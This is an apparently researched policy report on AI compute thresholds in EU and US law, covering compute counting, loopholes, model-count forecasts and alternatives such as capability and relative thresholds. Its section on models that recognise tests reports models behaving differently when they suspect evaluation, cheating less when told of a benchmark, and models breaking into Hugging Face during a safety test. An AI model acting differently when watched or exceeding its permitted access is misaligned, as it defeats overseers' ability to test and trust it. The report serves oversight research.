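Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If this synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute used for data the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If the data is public, none of this compute counts, because it may be impossible to tell the data apart from other public text.

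Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Generating 20 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would therefore take 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and kept this generated data private would count a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it had used an equivalent public dataset instead, the total would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an equally capable model would fall below the threshold.

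Erben and colleagues advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that developers can transfer such data between models like any other dataset, that auditors can't easily identify it, and that a company making its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of training compute. That left the Commission little room to follow their advice. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data generation.

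#### Distillation

In Europe, the training compute counted for a distilled "student" model includes the compute used to train the student and to generate any private data from its "teacher", but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher, 10^24 to generate private data from it and 2 × 10^24 to train the student, the student's total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

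The student model may still have duties if the same company made the teacher model, because the Commission treats what a developer derives from one pre-training run as a single model and mentions distillation in that context. A rival that distilled the same teacher would have no such link to the original run. It also couldn't observe how much compute the teacher's owner used to produce the outputs, so it would have to estimate the amount.

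New York has dropped its clause on distilled models, so a student model whose own training compute is low now falls outside the definition in both New York and California, no matter how capable its teacher is.

#### Reused and merged models

Developers sometimes average the weights of several models or build finished models into a larger one. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the weights, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^26 FLOP once combined. If the developer joined them into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly draws on capabilities the parts already have. They accept that a developer could leave compute uncounted under their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this but overstates what merging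 achieves, and might discourage developers from merging models. California's reference to "material modifications" does not settle how to count compute for combined models.

#### Failed runs

Before and during a large training run, developers carry out many experiments that never become part of the model. The Commission doesn't count these if they only teach staff what works, and it also excludes safety evaluations and red-teaming. Erben and colleagues likewise exclude abandoned experiments. But if a developer continues training the weights from an abandoned run, the earlier compute counts because it contributed to the final model. California's definition starts with the original training run and doesn't mention earlier experiments.

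Leaving out experiments ties the total to a particular model. It also means two models with the same official total may have had very different development costs, which is one reason Michigan's bill takes a developer's yearly spending into account as well.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose corrections for several techniques that raise a model's capability without adding much to its official compute. One of these is fine-tuning, which they address because President Biden's executive order left unclear whether it counted. They report that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original training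 compute.

A minimum of this kind would spare developers from tracking every small adjustment, but it would also let them leave fine-tuning out of the count by keeping it below the minimum. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 14% would count as 9 × 10^24, even though the total was 1.03 × 10^25. Europe and California already count a developer's own fine-tuning without a minimum, so adopting the proposal there would loosen the rules.

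The evidence for 15% also concerns general performance, while smaller amounts of fine-tuning can greatly improve a specific skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show gains in three model families from fine-tuning that took less than 10% of the original compute. They reply that fine-tuning mostly adapts abilities a model already has. A regulator can ignore a small amount of fine-tuning if the threshold is meant to identify the most capable general models, but not if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous skill.

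Erben and colleagues propose an even higher minimum for detailed record-keeping. Developers could skip it for techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for details. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds separate models by factors of ten, so a 20% error seldom matters. This is true of most models but not of those close to a threshold, whose developers have the most reason to choose their techniques carefully.

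For distilled and otherwise reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend assuming that the technique reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to ten. A distilled model with an official total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 3 × 10^25. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they estimate savings of 20% to 76%. An expanded model with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 6 × 10^24 at the low end of that range, well below the European threshold, and about 2 × 10^25 at the high end, twice the threshold. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and they call for more research. Until that research is done, a multiplier would replace a count of operations with a disputed judgement about how useful those operations were.

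They also want regulators to consider inference compute, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers. A developer planning a training run can't know how much compute its customers will later use, so counting inference compute would be hard to combine with a duty that begins before training.

### Who does the counting

Developers calculate their own training compute under all these laws. In Europe, a developer must estimate the total before the main training run begins, and any notification must include the figure and describe the method. The developer must also document its assumptions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and the United States have relied on self-reported figures without an independent technical way to check them (see the later section on inspection).

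For now, disputes over counting may stay mostly private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. This probably helps developers with unusual training methods, but other governments can't easily copy answers the office gives in private.

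Leading developers seldom publish their totals, so outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate them. They use the same two formulas, filling in missing values from technical papers, company statements, press reports and comparable models. When developers disclose enough for both methods, the results usually agree within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. Estimates for developers that disclose less can be much further off.

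Suppose an outsider knows only that a company trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 35 days. With 16-bit numbers and 20% utilisation, total compute would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, it would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of six, while the European and Californian thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

The other formula requires a token count, which is often unavailable. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, objected during the Commission's consultation that outsiders can usually find a model's parameter count but have more trouble finding how many tokens its developer used. This uncertainty shows in Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's level for general-purpose models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported when the guidelines came out that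 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and considered another 126 possible, so more than a third of the candidates were uncertain.

Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute normally produces such scores. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method to find developers that have failed to report a large training run. It works poorly for unusually efficient models. The resulting estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method relies on that assumption.

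### What a common standard would have to fix

Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different designs and training techniques. In a hypothetical project, for example, a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 0.5 × 10^24 for weight updates in reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 to generate the answers used in that reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^24 for private synthetic data and 4 × 10^24 for failed experiments. Some of the synthetic data comes from a teacher model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

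| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the answers written for reinforcement learning, as Erben and colleagues advise | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Also private synthetic data, as in the European guidelines | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also failed experiments | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

A project ten times as large would raise the same problem at 10^26. To reach the same total for the same model, two states would have to agree on which of these stages count, how to treat integer operations, and whether a company that builds on another's weights must count the compute used to train them.

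The states would also need to agree on when duties begin. A forecast made before training and a total calculated at release may fall on different sides of a threshold, and so may two honest estimates of the same run. The states would have to decide whether duties begin when the central estimate exceeds the threshold or when the top of its margin of error does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published measurement guidance that Erben and colleagues use as their starting point, and the European guidelines could serve as a draft for other governments. However, developers helped write the Forum's guidance and have an interest in narrow definitions, and the European guidelines reflect the wording of one law. Training methods also change quickly, and the Commission says that its list of exclusions may change with them. If one state updated its list and another didn't, their totals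 would diverge again even if both laws kept the same threshold. A shared standard would therefore also need a procedure for changing the rules together.

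## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Among models of the same generation trained in similar ways, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. The link is much weaker between models from different years, and between models that spend different amounts of time computing their answers. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while some capable ones stay below it.

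Epoch AI tested the link between training compute and test scores while trying to estimate compute for developers that don't publish it. It took language models with known training compute and predicted each one's compute from its test scores, leaving that model out of the data used for the prediction. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a fairly close relationship for thresholds set at powers of ten. But Epoch AI based the predictions on a group of relatively efficient models. It also declined to use the method for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. And the method put one tested model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, on the wrong side of the European threshold. The model took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25.

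### How many models are above the thresholds

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training each year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance, which together account for the fivefold growth.

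At this rate, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the threshold. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it could sustain 40% of its peak speed, it would perform 10^25 operations in under five hours and 10^26 in about two days.

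Counting the models above each threshold is harder, because outsiders tend to know least about the training compute of the most capable models. Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 in mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. It had precise estimates for only nine of the 33. Its estimates for ten others on the list were speculative, including those for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the strongest models of the time.

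The same list places only Grok 3 above 10^26 with any confidence. It also places Claude Opus 4 there, but speculatively, and puts GPT-4.5 below that, at 6.4 × 10^25. The three models that CSIS counted in May 2026 include GPT-4.5 but not Claude Opus 4. With only three models counted, one revised estimate changes the total by a third.

### What forecasters expected

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, assuming that models ten times as large would continue to receive roughly ten times as much of the total, as they had in past data.

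| Models released by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include old models that hardly anyone uses any more. Kumar and Manning also warn that these are not counts of regulated models. Developers may not offer some of the models in Europe, for instance, and companies that modify a model could add to the number. As a check, they ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and the ranges contained the true count in every year. However, they had fitted the method to data from those years, which weakens this support.

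A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It forecast about 10 by 2027 if investment stalled and about 80 if investment boomed.

The three models known in May 2026 match the bottom of Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of 2025 and are well short of Epoch AI's pessimistic forecast for the start of 2027. Developers may have put new compute into other uses, such as running models and experiments, or they may have kept some large training runs secret. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in a little over three months, though nobody has publicly identified one. The known count is best read as a minimum, and it can't show that the forecasts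 were wrong.

If the forecasts are roughly right, fixed compute thresholds will stop singling out a small group of models. The median forecast is that 48 models will cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would cover a steadier number. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change between 2025 and 2028.

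### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better training methods, model designs and use of data. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, for language models, these improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every nine months.

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On this estimate, a developer could have matched it with less than 10^25 after about ten months, around the beginning of 2024. Forty-five months have now passed since its release, enough for five halvings:

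2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every nine months, matching GPT-4 today would take about one-fifteenth of the European threshold. The nine-month estimate is uncertain and predates reasoning models, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If each halving took a full year, matching GPT-4 today would still take only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

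The same arithmetic applies to models that are still powerful. If a capability first needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the compute needed to reach it would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 after 21 months, in the spring of 2027, and below Europe's after a little more than four years.

Newer designs may speed this up. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They expect such models to make the current thresholds obsolete. As efficiency improves, a particular number of operations no longer stands for a particular level of capability. But efficiency doesn't by itself stop training compute from picking out the most capable models, because a company that trains more efficiently can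 use the compute it saves to train a stronger model, and a company with more chips can do so on a larger scale.

Pistillo and colleagues still see some value in watching the frontier. New capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and governments can use the interval before cheaper models catch up to study those capabilities and prepare defences. The interval may be short. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

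### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, capability has grown faster than before for the same growth in training compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

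That figure combines two changes. Developers now use more reinforcement learning, which the laws treat as training. They also let finished models compute for longer on each question, which does not count toward any training threshold.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effects on governance are ambiguous if developers mostly use the extra inference inside the company, to produce material for training the next model. If customers mostly use it after release, he argues, it could derail governance based on training compute thresholds. The European guidelines capture much of the first case, because they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but none of the second.

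The model from the previous section, for example, had 100 billion active parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a customer lets it work through a million tokens instead, it uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much, and may solve problems that the short answer would not. The model's official training compute stays the same, and even the long answer uses less than a ten-millionth of that amount.

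This kind of use is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer to critics of thresholds in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a Californian working group on frontier models. They point out that, for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. That supports using training compute to rank models, but not to judge what a particular model can do once its users pay for more inference, where the evidence since 2024 favours the critics.

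### Distillation

Nobody knows precisely how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos take a tenfold saving as their upper limit. With that saving, a rival could approach the capabilities of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP by using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold but above Europe's.

Distillation makes thresholds less effective at limiting who holds a capability, particularly when the company copying the model is in another country. It does less damage to their use as an early warning, because someone has to train the stronger model first, and that run is likely to exceed the threshold. Weil and colleagues suggest treating the two purposes separately. Regulators could exempt near-copies of a covered model from rules that mainly require paperwork, but rules meant to prevent a specific kind of harm may have to extend to distilled models as well.

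Unlike the problems above, spreading a training run over many sites doesn't weaken the link between compute and capability, because the operations still add up to the same total. It does make the run harder to find, which a later section covers.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail.

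Part of her evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with 22 times as many parameters. The gap is smaller in training compute, the measure the laws use, because Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. A fivefold reduction in under a year is still faster than the average rate of algorithmic progress, and it is enough to move a model across a threshold.

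Hooker also argued that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so there is no basis for claiming that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They add that other abilities appeared at other scales, and that some researchers think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models. Unlike Hooker, they see this unpredictability as a reason to examine large models, which may have abilities that nobody foresaw.

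This answers the objection that thresholds require accurate prediction, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that Europe and the United States chose different thresholds without explaining why. Weil and colleagues accept that any exact number is somewhat arbitrary and compare the choice to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66. That comparison is fair for small differences but less convincing for two thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

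The main defence of thresholds is that Hooker expects too much of them. Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues treat compute only as a first step, "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and they want a procedure for updating the threshold. Some false alarms are acceptable if the next step removes them, but that step can't catch a dangerous model that the filter missed, so small and specialised models are the harder problem for this defence.

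Some rules already make an exception for one such group, systems trained mainly on biological sequences. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, but lowers the threshold to 10^24 for these biological systems. President Biden's executive order had a similar exception, at 10^23. The lower thresholds amount to accepting part of Hooker's argument, since they imply that the same amount of compute indicates different levels of risk in different fields.

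Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release a more error-prone model, or choose a design because it uses fewer operations rather than because it is better. They give no example of this happening. A leading company seems unlikely to do it, because a weaker model would cost it far more than a compliance report, but a smaller developer close to 10^25 operations might find it worthwhile.

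Both sides agree that a number fixed in law will go out of date. Hooker proposed thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk (see the next section). Weil and colleagues say that updating is perhaps the most important part of any AI policy. They recommend regular reviews by a competent body and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that officials can't stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots. California adopted a weak version of these reviews. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must assess whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects the state of the technology.

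### The dispute over Europe's threshold

The problem is most pressing for the European Union because its threshold is the lowest. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Two models from the French company Mistral on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, are over the present threshold but would be far below one of 10^26.

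Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. Developers can already contest the presumption of systemic risk, so the experts presumably wanted something easier to use. Their reasoning differs from that of France and Germany. Their proposal would correct the threshold while keeping scrutiny on the models that deserve it, whichever country they come from.

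The Commission can change the threshold itself, and in July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. By February 2026 a review of the threshold was on an internal list of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the threshold is supposed to indicate.

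Two months later it still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 in the following months, and that experts and governments were urging an update. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because companies had spent a year preparing for the existing rule, and changing the threshold just before enforcement begins makes the law harder to plan for.

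Enforcement began with the threshold still at 10^25. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of this year is 77 models above the threshold, or about two for each member of staff. If staffing stayed the same, there would be more than four for each by the end of 2028.

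So far the Commission's best-known enforcement work concerns companies that any plausible threshold would cover. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If officials concentrate on the leading developers, a low threshold creates less work for the Commission than the model counts suggest. Smaller companies above the threshold still have to meet the full duties, whether or not the Commission reviews the results.

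### Why the threshold can't move both ways

Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models, and lowering it would catch efficient ones. Suppose that when a government adopts a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest and is also the least compute that can produce some dangerous capability, such as detailed help with making a pathogen. If the training compute of the largest models then grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for that capability halves every nine months, the threshold would soon have to rise to single out models near the frontier, but fall to cover every model that could have the capability.

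| Years after adoption | Threshold that stays within a factor of ten of the largest model | Threshold that still catches the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^23 |

After two years the numbers differ by a factor of about 160. A government that keeps the threshold at 10^25 covers many models no longer near the frontier and misses some that have the dangerous capability. Weil and colleagues foresaw this outcome, in which a threshold is both too broad and too narrow.

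How the compute threshold should change depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold as the frontier advances. If the concern is pathogens, it matters little whether a model is still among the most advanced, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029 unless defences have improved.

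Based on Epoch AI's list, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have freed Mistral's models from the presumption, but also GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover many more models, including more from the universities and small firms that a compute threshold is meant to exempt. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data had 4 models above 10^25 and 19 above 10^24.

For states that share a threshold, this disagreement is as much about purpose as about numbers. States that mainly want to watch the leading developers can agree to raise the threshold on a schedule, but those that want to keep a capability out of circulation have to lower it repeatedly. Each reduction brings in training runs that need fewer chips and are harder to detect (see the later section on hidden data centres). The July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the American threshold but not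 lower it, so it would have suited only the first group.

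## What could replace or supplement a compute number?

A rule could cover models based on what they can do in tests, how they rank against other models, or how much their developers spend. Each would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, but each also has gaps. Several proposals therefore combine criteria, usually with compute as the first filter.

### Capability thresholds

Leading developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they would treat as dangerous and how they would respond. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets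 from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

No single test measures either ability. Evaluators build tasks that approximate each one and run the model with its safeguards off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model has the ability as defined.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a good example in December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months creating it with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none.

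OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range. AISI reported then that Mythos Preview completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

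The results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, though this took some judgement. Zero Energy fits the second part of OpenAI's definition, an attack on a hardened target, but a simulation is weaker evidence about real-world critical systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. A stricter assessor might have kept GPT-6 Astra at High. OpenAI itself initially said that it could not rule out the Critical level. A law would have to specify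 whether being unable to rule it out is enough, or whether the evidence must show that the model has the ability.

The rating matters because of the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. The company chooses these measures itself under a voluntary framework, whereas a statute could require them.

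Legislators could set a legal threshold based on what a model can do and name a body to judge which models meet it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would cover an efficient or distilled model with those capabilities, even if it took little compute to train.

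Two states could still apply the same definition differently. Suppose both used Zero Energy, but one stopped every run after 24 hours. That state would record at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs as failures, while the other would count all 11 as successes. The states would have to agree on a time limit, the tools a model may use, and how many successes are enough.

Capability tests also come too late to trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for one. Tests also go out of date, because a range that every frontier model can solve no longer helps to rank them. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer.

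### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

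Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring that. In 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

The direction seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. This was a quick experiment in a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites stronger evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company. Their researchers found that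 a model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. Both results suggest that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results substantially, but telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by marking every model down by the same amount.

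When a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. A model can't fake a break-in, so the successes on Zero Energy count whether or not the models thought they were being tested. A failure is weaker evidence because the model might have held back. A regulator can therefore rely on a success to impose duties, but should be slower to lift them after a failure.

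One response is to test models earlier and with better access. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, within about a week of its launch. Early access gives officials a chance to act before release, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising the test. Testing also takes staff and computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are short of time and face soaring compute costs. The tests themselves can be risky. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

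Another option is to use several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Records of real work at least partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. But the developer holds those records, so a regulator would need a right to see them.

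Evaluators can also check whether models can tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can identify a particular benchmark as a test. A regulator could use it to find and replace the benchmarks that models identify most easily, although next year's models may identify tests that current models miss.

### Relative thresholds

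A relative threshold rises as developers train models with more compute. One version would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Grok 4 is the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a developer then disclosed a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 would immediately stop being covered, even though the model itself had not changed.

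A regulator could avoid such jumps by publishing a new number once a year. It would still need to know how much compute the largest run used, which leading developers seldom disclose. If one state counted a foreign or secret run that another left out, their thresholds could differ by as much as the largest runs they counted.

A threshold can also compare models by capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's definition similarly covers models that outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These definitions would include an efficient model that fell below a compute threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk already uses this kind of comparison.

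A rule could instead cover a fixed number of models, such as the top five. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would exempt the sixth model even if it were almost as good as the fifth. Under any relative rule, a model drops out once enough others overtake it, even though it still has the same dangerous capabilities.

### Composite indices

To rank models by capability, a regulator needs a common scale. Developers report results on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may mean more than 90% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In the standard form of this kind of statistical model,

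expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units better should score 88%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that took both sets of tests.

Epoch AI then converts the abilities to a more convenient scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, explains that this scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has lately risen by 14 points a year, so a law could cover every model within 14 points of the leader, which would roughly mean every model no more than a year behind. If the leader scored 170, the threshold would be 156.

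This would cover reasoning models and distilled models on the same terms as other models. It could still miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field, because the index combines coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. The index also uses a model's best result across settings, including how long the model may think, so a score can depend on how much the tester spent.

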